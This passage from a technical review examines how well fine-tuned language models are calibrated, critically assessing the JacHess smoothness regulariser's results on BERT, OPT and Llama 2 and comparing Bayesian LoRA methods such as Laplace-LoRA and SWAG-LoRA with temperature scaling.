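JacHess penalises the Jacobian's norm, whereas Hoffman and colleagues penalise its square. The gradient of a squared penalty with respect to the norm shrinks as the norm approaches zero, while that of an unsquared penalty stays constant. The JacHess penalty alone would be lowest if every text had the same representation, because all the derivatives would then be zero. Such a model could not classify anything, so the cross-entropy loss has to counteract the penalty.

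### Weights from the pretrained model's smoothness

Before fine-tuning, the method measures the Jacobian norm of each layer in the pretrained model and collects the norms in a vector $j$. The preprint sets the weights by the rule

$$\lambda = \xi\,\text{softmax}(-j),$$

with the same weight for a layer's Jacobian and Hessian terms. If three layers have norms of 1, 2 and 3, their shares of the total weight $\xi$ are 67%, 24% and 9%. The smoothest layer gets the strongest penalty. It might seem more natural to concentrate on the roughest layers, and Jukić and Šnajder tried that too, but it gave lower accuracy.

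They argue, in terms close to the lost-features argument, that fine-tuning should keep the pretrained model's pattern of smooth and less smooth layers so that it does not dilute what the model has already learned. But the pretrained model only sets each layer's weight in the penalty. The penalty does not pull a layer back to its original smoothness, the way weight decay towards the pretrained weights pulls back a parameter. A layer that becomes much smoother than it was in pretraining incurs a smaller penalty.

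The softmax is also sensitive to the scale of the norms. If the three layers had norms of 10, 20 and 30, the first would get 99.995% of the weight. Norms of this size are plausible in large models, since a block that passed 4,096 numbers through unchanged would have a Jacobian norm of 64. The factor missing from the preprint's estimator would therefore matter, since dividing the three norms by 64 would bring the shares to about 39%, 33% and 28%. JacHess may smooth mostly one layer or all of them roughly equally, depending on the scale of the norms.

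The constant $\xi$ equals the learning rate, which is 0.00002 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 for LoRA. These weights are so small that, with full fine-tuning, the Jacobian terms would add only 0.02 to the loss if the norm were 1,000 in every layer. This is the same as the cross-entropy of one correct answer given 98% probability.

### Training with and without extra texts

JacHess has two modes. The simpler one adds the penalty to the cross-entropy on the labelled training examples, so every update serves both aims.

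The other mode computes the penalty on a separate set of unlabelled texts. Training alternates between minimising the cross-entropy on the labelled examples and minimising the penalty on the unlabelled ones. The default is 1,000 unlabelled texts, drawn from data not used for testing. This mode generally gave the higher GLUE scores.

Adding unlabelled texts could plausibly help, because they extend the smoothing to places where cross-entropy does not act directly. On labelled examples, the penalty smooths the network only around texts the model is also memorising. Because the penalty doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, it doesn't fade as PosCal's does once the model has fitted its training set. But for the same reason, with or without unlabelled texts, it doesn't indicate how much smoothing would bring confidence into line with accuracy.

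The second mode makes training on Llama 2 take 3.2 times as long if the unlabelled set is as large as the training set. The extra time grows in proportion to the number of unlabelled texts. With 1,000 of them and 10,000 labelled examples, the size at which Jukić and Šnajder cap the training sets of larger tasks, the factor is

$$1 + \frac{3.2 - 1}{10} = 1.22.$$

The slowdown is greater for small tasks. By the same formula, training takes about 1.6 times as long on MRPC and 1.9 times as long on RTE, though these runs are short anyway. Hoffman and colleagues measured a factor of about 1.3 for their simpler penalty on a small image network, and at most about 2 on a larger one. The penalty applies only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as one trained without it.

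### Whether smoothness explains better calibration

In the thesis, Jukić argues that robustness links smoothness to calibration. When the input changes, a model with smooth representations gives stable predictions and its confidence changes gradually, so it should be less overconfident on unfamiliar text.

Suppose the logit gap of a two-class classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The gap is zero on the decision boundary, so for any text it is at most twice the text's distance from the boundary. At a distance of one unit, the gap is at most 2 and the confidence at most 0.88. At three units, the limits are 6 and 0.9975. If most errors lie close to the boundary, the limit lowers confidence where the classifier is most likely to be wrong. Without such a limit, confidence could jump from 0.50 to 0.99 between two nearly identical inputs.

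However, robustness alone cannot improve calibration. Tripling all the logits also triples the gap, its gradient and its Hessian, so the safe distance in the bound by Mustafa and colleagues stays the same. The classifier gives the same answers and withstands the same changes to its input, but a confidence of 0.88 becomes 0.9975. To improve calibration, a penalty has to limit the absolute slope of the logits.

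JacHess does this only in part. The classification head computes the logit gap from the last hidden vector $h$ as $w^\top h + b$, where $w$ is the difference between the head's two rows of weights. The Lipschitz constants of the gap and of the hidden vector satisfy

$$L_{\text{gap}} \le \|w\|\,L_h.$$

The penalty acts on $L_h$. According to both the published paper and the thesis, the layers in the sum are the transformer blocks, and the linear head sits on top of the last block, so the penalty does not cover the head. Tripling the head's weights would therefore triple every logit gap, apart from the effect of the constant $b$, without increasing the penalty. The preprint uses "penultimate layer" for the logits and the later versions use it for hidden representations, but the definition of a layer is clear.

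In Llama 2, a smaller output from the last block can also lower the penalty without lowering the logits, because the model rescales that output before the head receives it.

The two older methods have neither loophole, because they differentiate the logits themselves. Yet Jukić and Šnajder report a lower average ECE with JacHess than with Cross-Hölder regularisation on all five models they tested, which suggests that calibration depends on more than limiting the slope of the logits.

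One possible explanation is that the head grows little in practice, as in Tomihari and Sato's full fine-tuning of RoBERTa, so a penalty on the encoder's layers would act in the right place. But the head grew by about half in Tomihari and Sato's experiment with LoRA, which Jukić and Šnajder use for their two largest models. It might grow more under JacHess, since wider gaps still reduce cross-entropy and JacHess does not penalise widening them through the head.

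JacHess could also help for reasons unrelated to smoothness. Training steps that apply only the penalty interrupt the fitting of the labels, as other regularisers do, and higher accuracy lowers the maximum ECE an overconfident classifier can have. Jukić and Šnajder tested a version that penalises only the logits, but they compared it with the full method on accuracy, not calibration. They also don't report measurements of the head's weights, which would show whether the head offsets the smoothing of the layers below it.

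The theory is not developed enough to decide the matter. Jukić calls for a more formal account of how smoothness relates to generalisation. Jukić and Šnajder cite *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (2020) for the link between smoothness and reliable uncertainty, but the paper also cautions that such constraints interact with losses, architectures and optimisation in ways that researchers do not yet fully understand. A direct test for JacHess would be to add the logits to the penalised layers, or to fix the size of the head's weights, and see whether ECE falls further.

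## JacHess against plain fine-tuning on BERT, OPT and Llama 2

Jukić and Šnajder compared JacHess with plain fine-tuning on five pretrained models. On the binary GLUE tasks, JacHess lowered the average ECE of every model, most for Llama 2, where it halved from 0.034 to 0.017. JacHess also made every model more accurate, which makes the claim that it improves calibration harder to assess, because higher accuracy by itself lowers both the Brier score and the highest ECE that overconfidence can produce.

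### The set-up

The models are BERT (110 million parameters), OPT in three sizes (125 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion) and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The two largest were fine-tuned with LoRA because they were too big for the available graphics cards, and the others were fully fine-tuned. The eight tasks were the six binary ones, MNLI and STS-B. Training used at most 10,000 examples per task, which leaves out 97% of QQP's training set but none of CoLA's, MRPC's or RTE's. Every score is an average over five random seeds on the development sets.

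Jukić and Šnajder ran JacHess in both its modes, on the training texts alone and with 1,000 extra unlabelled texts. They do not say where the extra texts came from, but GLUE's test sets could have supplied them, because only the labels are private and the sets are large enough even for the small tasks.

The competing methods include the two older penalties on the logits (Jacobian and Cross-Hölder regularisation) and an L2 penalty on the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Task-adaptive pretraining continues language-model training on unlabelled text from the task before fine-tuning.

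Neither the paper nor Jukić's thesis gives the number of training epochs. This matters because longer training tends to make a plainly fine-tuned model more overconfident.

The task scores suggest that the plain models could have been stronger. Plain BERT scored 0.466 on CoLA and 0.852 on MRPC, while Jung and colleagues' plain BERT scored 0.567 and 0.882 on the same development sets. Even with JacHess, BERT scored slightly lower than theirs, at 0.557 and 0.864. The cap on training examples cannot explain the difference between the plain models, because both tasks have fewer examples than the cap. Shorter training or other settings could explain it.

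The cap probably lowers accuracy on the larger tasks. Jukić and Šnajder justify it in their preprint by saying that GLUE performance typically levels off beyond 10,000 examples. But their plain BERT scored 70% on MNLI, compared with 84% for Jung and colleagues, who trained on nearly the whole set.

### Task scores

The table shows the average score over the eight tasks. The score is F1 on MRPC and QQP, a correlation coefficient on CoLA and STS-B, and accuracy on the other four.

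| Method | BERT | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | Llama 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.868 |
| L2 penalty | 0.758 | 0.706 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.866 |
| SAM | 0.754 | 0.715 | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Task-adaptive pretraining | 0.766 | 0.722 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.875 |
| Jacobian, extra texts | 0.753 | 0.704 | 0.830 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Cross-Hölder, extra texts | 0.762 | 0.715 | 0.837 | 0.850 | 0.866 |
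| JacHess, training texts | 0.765 | 0.724 | 0.838 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| JacHess, extra texts | 0.783 | 0.739 | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.895 |

With extra texts, JacHess has the highest average for every model, 2.0 to 4.5 points above plain fine-tuning. The gain is largest for OPT-125M, partly because its baseline was poor. On MRPC, plain fine-tuning gave OPT-125M an F1 of 0.760, below the score of about 0.81 it would get by always answering "equivalent". JacHess raised its F1 to 0.835.

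Jukić and Šnajder write that the relative improvement is especially pronounced in the larger models. This is true only when improvement is measured as a share of the gap to a perfect score. JacHess closes about 20% of that gap for Llama 2, and between 11% and 17% for the other four models.

Much of JacHess's gain depends on the extra unlabelled texts. For the two largest models, applying the penalty to training texts alone gives less than a third of the gain. Without the unlabelled texts, JacHess does about as well as task-adaptive pretraining, the strongest competitor, which does use unlabelled text. Task-adaptive pretraining may have been at a disadvantage, because every method that needs unlabelled data was apparently limited to a 1,000-text sample, which is very small for continued pretraining.

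JacHess with extra texts beat the plain baseline in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and task, and Jukić and Šnajder mark 35 of these improvements as statistically significant. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the runs of both methods together, and corrected for multiple comparisons. With five runs per method, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2/252, or about 0.008. Correcting for seven or more comparisons would raise even that above 0.05, so the correction must have covered at most six comparisons at a time, perhaps just the two versions of JacHess on each task.

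The test also measures only the variation between training runs, because every run is evaluated on the same development examples. On RTE, Llama 2's gain of 3.2 points is about nine more correct answers out of 277.

### The calibration results

Jukić and Šnajder report calibration for only three of the methods: plain fine-tuning, and Cross-Hölder regularisation and JacHess with extra texts. The figures are averages over the six binary tasks, and the ECE uses eight bins.

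| Model | Brier, plain | Brier, Cross-Hölder | Brier, JacHess | ECE, plain | ECE, Cross-Hölder | ECE, JacHess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| OPT-125M | 0.256 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.184 | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.094 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Llama 2 | 0.167 | 0.163 | 0.089 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

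JacHess has the lowest figure in every row. Cross-Hölder regularisation comes second for four models but makes OPT-1.3B slightly worse on both measures, even though it raises that model's average task score from 0.826 to 0.837.

Estimating how much of the lower ECE could come from higher accuracy requires error rates. The paper gives accuracy for SST-2, QNLI and RTE, but not for MRPC, QQP and CoLA. If a classifier makes as many false positives as false negatives, its error rate is $2\pi(1-F_1)$ on MRPC and QQP, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, and $2\pi(1-\pi)(1-r)$ on CoLA, where $r$ is the correlation coefficient. With positive shares of 68% for MRPC, 37% for QQP and 69% for CoLA, Llama 2's average error rate falls from about 11% with plain fine-tuning to 8% with JacHess.

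With JacHess, Llama 2's error rate fell by about a quarter and its ECE by half. ECE also fell by a larger percentage than the error rate for the other models. For OPT-6.7B, ECE fell by 35% and the error rate by 17%. The gap was narrowest for BERT, whose ECE fell by 17% and error rate by 11%. JacHess therefore seems to bring confidence closer to accuracy than the lower error rate alone would explain.

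The remaining calibration errors are close to the limit of what these development sets can measure. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of around 0.03 on RTE, because chance makes accuracy differ from confidence when a bin holds only a few dozen examples. The larger tasks have much less of this noise. By a rough estimate, a perfectly calibrated classifier would average a little above 0.01 over the six tasks, so Llama 2's 0.017 leaves little room for improvement. The noise also makes small differences, such as the one between BERT's 0.039 and 0.035, hard to interpret, and the paper gives no error bars for ECE.

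The calibration plots cover only Llama 2, with one plot for each binary task. Each shows the actual share of positive examples against the average predicted probability of the positive class. An overconfident classifier's curve is flatter than the diagonal, because positives are more common than predicted at low probabilities and less common at high ones. Jukić and Šnajder write that JacHess follows the diagonal closely and does better than both alternatives, and in the thesis Jukić calls the alignment "near-perfect". The plots combine the predictions of all five runs, so overconfidence in one run could partly cancel out underconfidence in another.

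### How much of the Brier improvement is calibration

Llama 2's Brier score fell by 0.078, from 0.167 to 0.089. The reliability (calibration) part of the score averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. No gap can exceed 1, so squaring never makes it larger, and reliability cannot exceed ECE, either on one task or averaged over several. Llama 2 with plain fine-tuning had an ECE of 0.034, so better calibration can account for at most 0.034 of the fall, or 0.068 if the score sums over both classes.

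Those limits are far too high, because reaching them would require all the miscalibration to come from answers that were given with complete certainty and were always wrong. If no bin is off by more than 0.20, the limits drop to 0.007 and 0.014, or 9% and 17% of the improvement. If every bin were off by exactly 0.034, perfect calibration would lower the score by only about 0.001, or 0.002 in the summed form.

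The reported scores fit a Brier score summed over classes better than the single-class score the thesis defines. Because resolution is subtracted, a single-class Brier score cannot exceed reliability plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and therefore cannot exceed ECE plus that product. For plain Llama 2, the product averages about 0.094 over the six tasks, which gives a maximum of 0.128, but the reported score is 0.167. The other four plain models also exceed their maximums, by 0.014 to 0.045. Halving the scores brings all five well below their maximums.

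If the scores do sum over both classes, we can estimate how much of each improvement comes from accuracy, by doubling the change in accuracy × (1 − accuracy):

| Model | Error rate, plain | Error rate, JacHess | Fall in Brier score | Due to accuracy | Remainder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 21% | 18% | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| OPT-125M | 26% | 22% | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| OPT-1.3B | 14% | 12% | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
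| OPT-6.7B | 13% | 11% | 0.095 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Llama 2 | 11% | 8% | 0.078 | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Higher accuracy explains almost all of the improvement for BERT and OPT-1.3B, and about three-quarters of it for OPT-125M. The rest comes from a combination of better calibration and better resolution (confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly).

The two largest models have much larger remainders. Calibration can explain only about 0.015 of each if no bin is off by more than 0.20, so most of the remainder would have to be better resolution. That would be valuable, because on a two-class task temperature scaling cannot change which answers rank as more certain. But Jukić and Šnajder do not measure resolution directly, which they could do by testing how well confidence predicts which answers are wrong. It is also unclear why the effect would appear only in these two models,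 which are both the largest and the only ones trained with LoRA.

These estimates assume that the task scores, Brier scores and ECE come from the same predictions. They also ignore differences in confidence within a bin, which could matter with only eight bins. If the bins divide the range from 0 to 1 equally, the top one covers every confidence above 0.875, and overconfidence and underconfidence within it cancel out. The true miscalibration could then be larger than the ECE, and so could its share of the Brier improvement.

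### Which parts of the penalty matter

Jukić and Šnajder tested several variants of JacHess with extra texts. The standard version gives smoother layers more weight and samples ten output dimensions per layer for the curvature term. The table gives average scores over the eight tasks.

| Variant | BERT | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | Llama 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.868 |
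| Logits only | 0.743 | 0.709 | 0.832 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| No curvature term | 0.764 | 0.698 | 0.821 | 0.849 | 0.873 |
| Equal weight on every layer | 0.775 | 0.726 | 0.845 | 0.868 | 0.883 |
| More weight on rougher layers | 0.733 | 0.692 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| Fifty sampled dimensions | 0.754 | 0.713 | 0.831 | 0.857 | 0.880 |
| Standard JacHess | 0.783 | 0.739 | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.895 |

Without the curvature term, JacHess scores hardly better than plain fine-tuning, and slightly worse on OPT-1.3B. Limiting the slope of the representations therefore adds little to the task scores by itself. This fits poorly with the argument that smoothness improves calibration by stopping confidence from rising steeply near the decision boundary. The curvature term could still help indirectly, by keeping slopes low over a wider region around each text.

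Penalising only the logits also gives small gains, except for BERT, which does worse. According to the table's caption, this variant covers only the logits' Hessians, so it may drop the slope term as well as the inner layers. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of penalising the inner layers.

Layer weighting has a large effect. Concentrating the penalty on the rougher layers makes every model worse than using no regulariser, by almost five points for Llama 2. Equal weights keep most of the gain for the smaller models but only about half for Llama 2. Sampling 50 dimensions instead of ten also lowers the scores, which Jukić and Šnajder attribute to excessive smoothing. But more dimensions also make the penalty stronger, so a weaker penalty on 50 dimensions might have done as well as the standard version.

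They also varied the number of extra texts for the two largest models. Most of the gain came from the first 1,000. After that the scores hardly rose, although they continued to vary less from run to run.

The paper reports scores for all these variants on the same development sets as its main results, and it describes no separate validation data. JacHess's settings may therefore be slightly overfit to these examples. The paper also does not report how strong the L2, Jacobian and Cross-Hölder penalties were, or whether they received the same amount of tuning.

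None of the variants has a reported ECE or Brier score. The curvature term and the layer weighting clearly affect accuracy, but it is unknown whether, or how much, they affect calibration.

### Damaged text and unfamiliar sources

Jukić argues that JacHess improves calibration by making models more robust. If so, the models that gain the most robustness should also gain the most in calibration. One robustness test, run after fine-tuning, replaced 5% to 20% of the tokens in each text with an "unknown" token. The table shows JacHess's lead over plain fine-tuning in points, with extra texts.

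| Model | Intact text | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 15% replaced | 20% replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| OPT-125M | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

For three of the models, JacHess's lead over plain fine-tuning grows as the damage gets worse, so JacHess makes them more robust as well as more accurate. OPT-6.7B's lead stays about the same, so JacHess makes it more accurate but no more robust. Yet OPT-6.7B's ECE fell by 35%, more than BERT's or OPT-125M's. With only four models this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that JacHess improves calibration by making models more robust to missing words.

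Robustness to noise in the embeddings may be more relevant, because the penalty acts there directly. When Jukić and Šnajder added random noise to the embeddings, models trained with JacHess kept their advantage as the noise grew. In the preprint, they note that Cross-Hölder regularisation did not significantly improve on plain fine-tuning in this test, and suggest that JacHess does better because it covers all the layers.

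They also trained OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 on one dataset and tested them on another with a similar task. These are the scores for Llama 2:

| Training data | Test data | Plain | Cross-Hölder | JacHess |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDb (film reviews) | SST-2 | 0.892 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| RTE | QNLI | 0.768 | 0.780 | 0.796 |
| QNLI | RTE | 0.832 | 0.848 | 0.852 |
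| MRPC | QQP | 0.741 | 0.754 | 0.787 |
| QQP | MRPC | 0.790 | 0.812 | 0.861 |

JacHess beats plain fine-tuning on every pair, most clearly on paraphrases. The shift from QNLI to RTE is a strange test of unfamiliar data, though, because plain Llama 2 scored higher on RTE after training on QNLI than after training on RTE itself (0.781). QNLI's larger training set may explain this.

The paper does not report calibration for any of these pairs, which is unfortunate because the argument for smoothness is strongest on unfamiliar text, where temperature scaling has also performed worst.

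### Comparisons still missing

The most important missing baseline is temperature scaling, which brought plain BERT's ECE on Quora pairs below 1% by fitting a single number, whereas JacHess estimates second derivatives throughout training. The fairest comparison would apply a fitted temperature to both the plain and JacHess models. Any advantage from accuracy or better resolution would remain, but an advantage from smaller logits might disappear.

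The JacHess paper does not compare its method with label smoothing. It reports only task scores for the L2 penalty, SAM and task-adaptive pretraining, although the L2 penalty is the obvious way to limit logit growth with little compute. It also reports no ECE for JacHess without extra texts. We therefore cannot tell whether the calibration gain comes from smoothing in general or depends on smoothing around texts that the model has not memorised.

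Reporting ECE for each task would be just as useful. Plain fine-tuning is usually most overconfident on RTE and MRPC, but the paper gives only the six-task average. Llama 2's average drop of 0.017 could come from similar improvements on all six tasks, or from a drop of 0.10 on RTE and almost none on the other five. The significance tests can't distinguish these cases because they cover only the task scores.

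The preprint, the journal paper and the thesis report the same Brier scores, so they amount to one set of experiments. The journal paper also reports ECE. The code is public, but there seems to be no independent replication so far. In the thesis, Jukić names the restriction to GLUE-style classification and the extra training overhead as the method's main limitations, and proposes testing it on tasks such as summarisation and named entity recognition.

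## Bayesian treatment of the LoRA weights

Every method so far produces one set of weights and uses it for all predictions. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, many other sets would fit the training data about as well, but they would disagree on some new texts. On the Bayesian view, a classifier is overconfident because its predictions don't account for this disagreement, and the remedy is to average the predictions of all the plausible sets of weights. That is impractical for billions of weights, but LoRA, described earlier as a way to keep pretrained features, trains only a few million.

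### Averaging over plausible weights

Suppose a classifier has a single weight $w$ and gives an input $x$ the logit gap $wx$. It is trained on ten examples, all positive and all at $x = 1$, until $w$ reaches 6. The classifier then gives $x = 1$ a probability of 0.9975. But a weight of 3, which gives 0.953, is almost as plausible, because the ten labels are 63% as probable under it as under a weight of 6.

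If the plausible weights follow a normal distribution centred on 6, the average probability at $x = 1$ depends on how widely they spread:

| Standard deviation of the weight | Average probability |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.9975 |
| 1 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 0.871 |

The average falls because the probability is already near 1 and can fall much further than it can rise. A weight of 11 gives a probability of almost exactly 1, but a weight of 1 gives only 0.73. As the spread grows without limit, the average approaches one half.

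For a fitted logit gap $g$ with standard deviation $s$, the average is roughly

$$\sigma\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The square root acts as a temperature, but each text has its own. If the training data leave the gap for a text uncertain, $s$ is large and the confidence falls further. With two classes, averaging over this distribution never changes the predicted class. Unlike temperature scaling, though, it can change which answers rank as more certain.

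### How Laplace-LoRA works

Laplace-LoRA estimates the spread from the shape of the training loss. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues introduced it in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way. For Llama 2 at rank 8, this trains about six million weights.
2. Estimate the curvature $F$ of the training loss around the fitted weights. High curvature means that even a small change to a weight would make the fit much worse.
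3. Treat the weights as normally distributed around their fitted values, with covariance $\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior.
4. For each new text, convert the uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the logits, draw random sets of logits and average their softmax probabilities.

The full curvature matrix would have about 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues treat the layers as independent. They approximate each layer's part of the matrix by combining two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A cruder approximation that ignores all correlations between weights gave inconsistent results.

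The last step approximates the logits as a linear function of the LoRA weights. If $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to these weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights, the covariance of the logits is $J\Sigma J^\top$. This avoids running the network once per sample of the weights, but requires gradients for every new text.

In the one-weight example, each training example adds $p(1-p)$ to the curvature, which is only 0.0025 at a probability of 0.9975. Ten examples give a curvature of 0.025 and, without a prior, a standard deviation of 6.4. A thousand would reduce the standard deviation to 0.64. Because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the model grows more confident on its training set, memorising the labels increases the standard deviation. PosCal's penalty, by contrast, weakens as the model memorises them.

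### Choosing the prior without held-out data

The prior on the LoRA weights is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance $1/\lambda$. Zero weights correspond to the pretrained model. Using this prior during training would add an L2 penalty on the weights. Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay, so in their experiments the prior does not affect the fitted weights and only limits the posterior's spread around them. The Laplace approximation assumes that the fitted weights are the most probable ones under the posterior, which is not strictly true without the penalty.

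They choose $\lambda$ by maximising the model evidence, the probability of the training labels averaged over all the weights the prior allows. With one weight, its logarithm is approximately

$$\ln P(\text{labels} \mid w) - \frac{\lambda w^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+F}.$$

If $\lambda$ is too large, the second term is very negative because the prior makes the fitted weight improbable. If $\lambda$ is too small, the third term is very negative because the prior covers a wide range of weights, few of which fit the data. In the example, the best value is about 0.017, which gives the weight a standard deviation of 4.9 and lowers the probability from 0.9975 to about 0.87. With a thousand examples, the averaged probability would be 0.997.

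This calculation uses only the training set, which could matter on a task like RTE with few labels to spare.

### Results on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on six commonsense tasks with roughly 600 to 9,400 training examples each. Two of the tasks use WinoGrande training sets of different sizes, where the model chooses which of two options fills a blank. The easy and hard sets of ARC and OpenBookQA contain multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

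One experiment used the full training set and stopped training after 5,000 steps. Another held out a fifth of the training set to tune the temperature or the prior. The table shows results averaged over the six tasks. Test loss is the cross-entropy (negative log-likelihood) on the test questions.

| Method | Held-out labels | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Test loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain LoRA | No | 76.1 | 19.8 | 1.76 |
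| Dropout at prediction time | No | 76.1 | 18.8 | 1.58 |
| Ensemble of three LoRA models | No | 77.2 | 15.2 | 1.33 |
| Laplace, last layer | No | 76.1 | 15.8 | 0.97 |
| Laplace, all layers | No | 76.0 | 5.1 | 0.60 |
| Plain LoRA | Yes | 75.7 | 18.0 | 1.42 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 75.7 | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Laplace, last layer | Yes | 75.8 | 5.4 | 0.61 |
| Laplace, all layers | Yes | 76.1 | 4.8 | 0.57 |

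Keeping dropout on and averaging ten predictions barely helps. The ensemble gains a percentage point of accuracy but remains badly overconfident, presumably because its members are all overconfident and often agree.

Without held-out labels, Laplace-LoRA has to be applied to the LoRA weights in all layers, because almost all the uncertainty about the logits comes from the earlier ones. Applying it to the last layer alone works well only when the prior is tuned on held-out labels. That tuning can increase the variance of the logits until confidence is low enough, which is close to fitting a temperature.

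Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration error that Laplace-LoRA removes. Laplace-LoRA has the lower ECE on five of the six tasks, but temperature scaling does better on the hard ARC set (4.6% against 7.5%). Laplace-LoRA's largest advantage is on the smaller WinoGrande set (7.8% against 12.8%), where the held-out fifth has only about 130 examples. Neither method does well on that set, because accuracy is 67% and giving every answer a confidence of 0.67 would produce a test loss of 0.63, lower than the 0.66 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.68 for temperature scaling.

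Yang and colleagues also tested the OpenBookQA model on the two ARC sets and on four groups of university and professional exam questions. Average ECE was 19.2% for plain LoRA, 14.7% with temperature scaling and 12.9% with Laplace-LoRA. Most of Laplace-LoRA's lead came from ARC, whose questions resemble the training data. Temperature scaling was slightly better on law and health questions.

### GLUE results on RoBERTa

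An appendix applies Laplace-LoRA to RoBERTa on three of the binary GLUE tasks, with the development sets as test data. These are the ECE figures in percent:

| Model and task | Plain | Dropout | Laplace, training data only | Temperature, held-out data | Laplace, held-out data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base, RTE | 20.9 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Base, MRPC | 8.3 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
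| Base, CoLA | 8.6 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Large, RTE | 14.4 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Large, MRPC | 9.3 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Large, CoLA | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Average | 11.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

With held-out labels, I would call Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling a tie.

 

The average difference is 0.4 points, too small to mean much on development sets of this size. Test losses also differ by no more than 0.02 on any task. The RTE figures are further evidence that a single temperature can correct overconfidence on a small task, although it failed to do so in Tianxing He and colleagues' experiments.

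Choosing the prior from the training data alone works less well for RoBERTa-base than for Llama 2. RoBERTa-base still has an ECE of 12.4% on RTE, no better than with dropout. Yang and colleagues suspect that dropout helps RoBERTa more than Llama 2 because RoBERTa's classification head has an extra hidden layer with its own dropout. Holding out a fifth of the data to set a temperature gave a much lower average ECE, with average accuracy only about 0.4 points lower.

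### Sampling around a trained adapter

SWAG-LoRA estimates a distribution of plausible LoRA weights from copies saved during training. In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) keep the learning rate constant so that the weights continue to move around a good solution. They save the weights about once per pass through the training data, fit a normal distribution to the saved copies and average the predictions of 15 samples from it. A larger version, MultiSWAG, combines five training runs.

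Experiments on Llama 2 separate the effect of averaging the saved weights from the effect of sampling around that average. Using the mean weights as a single model raised average accuracy over four question-answering tasks from 72.6% to 76.1%, but its ECE was 17.8%. Sampling around the mean lowered ECE to 8.3% and reduced accuracy by about half a point. With five runs, sampling lowered ECE from 10.1% to 5.2%. Averaging predictions therefore improves calibration even when the centre of the distribution stays the same.

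MultiSWAG's accuracy and calibration were close to Laplace-LoRA's, but Onal and colleagues took the Laplace figures from the earlier paper, where the plain model was much more accurate on ARC. They did not compare their method with temperature scaling.

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that starts from a finished adapter and needs no gradients. The method adds random noise to the matrix $A$, scaled so that the noise in the full weight matrix is equally large in every direction the adapter can reach. A binary search then finds the largest noise level that changes the loss on a set of examples, such as part of the training set, by no more than 0.3%. Each prediction averages the outputs from ten noisy copies of the adapter.

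Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search is equivalent to a standard method of approximating the distribution of plausible weights. A larger tolerance permits more noise and lowers confidence further. They recommend a larger tolerance for overfitted adapters, but it is hard to know how much larger without held-out labels.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the method lowered plain LoRA's average ECE over five of the commonsense tasks from 11.1% to 8.3%. It worked better on adapters from BLoB, a method that learns the mean and spread of $A$ during fine-tuning. When the new noise replaced BLoB's learned spread, average ECE over all six tasks fell from 9.1% to 4.4%. The main comparison does not include temperature scaling.

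### Learning the spread during fine-tuning

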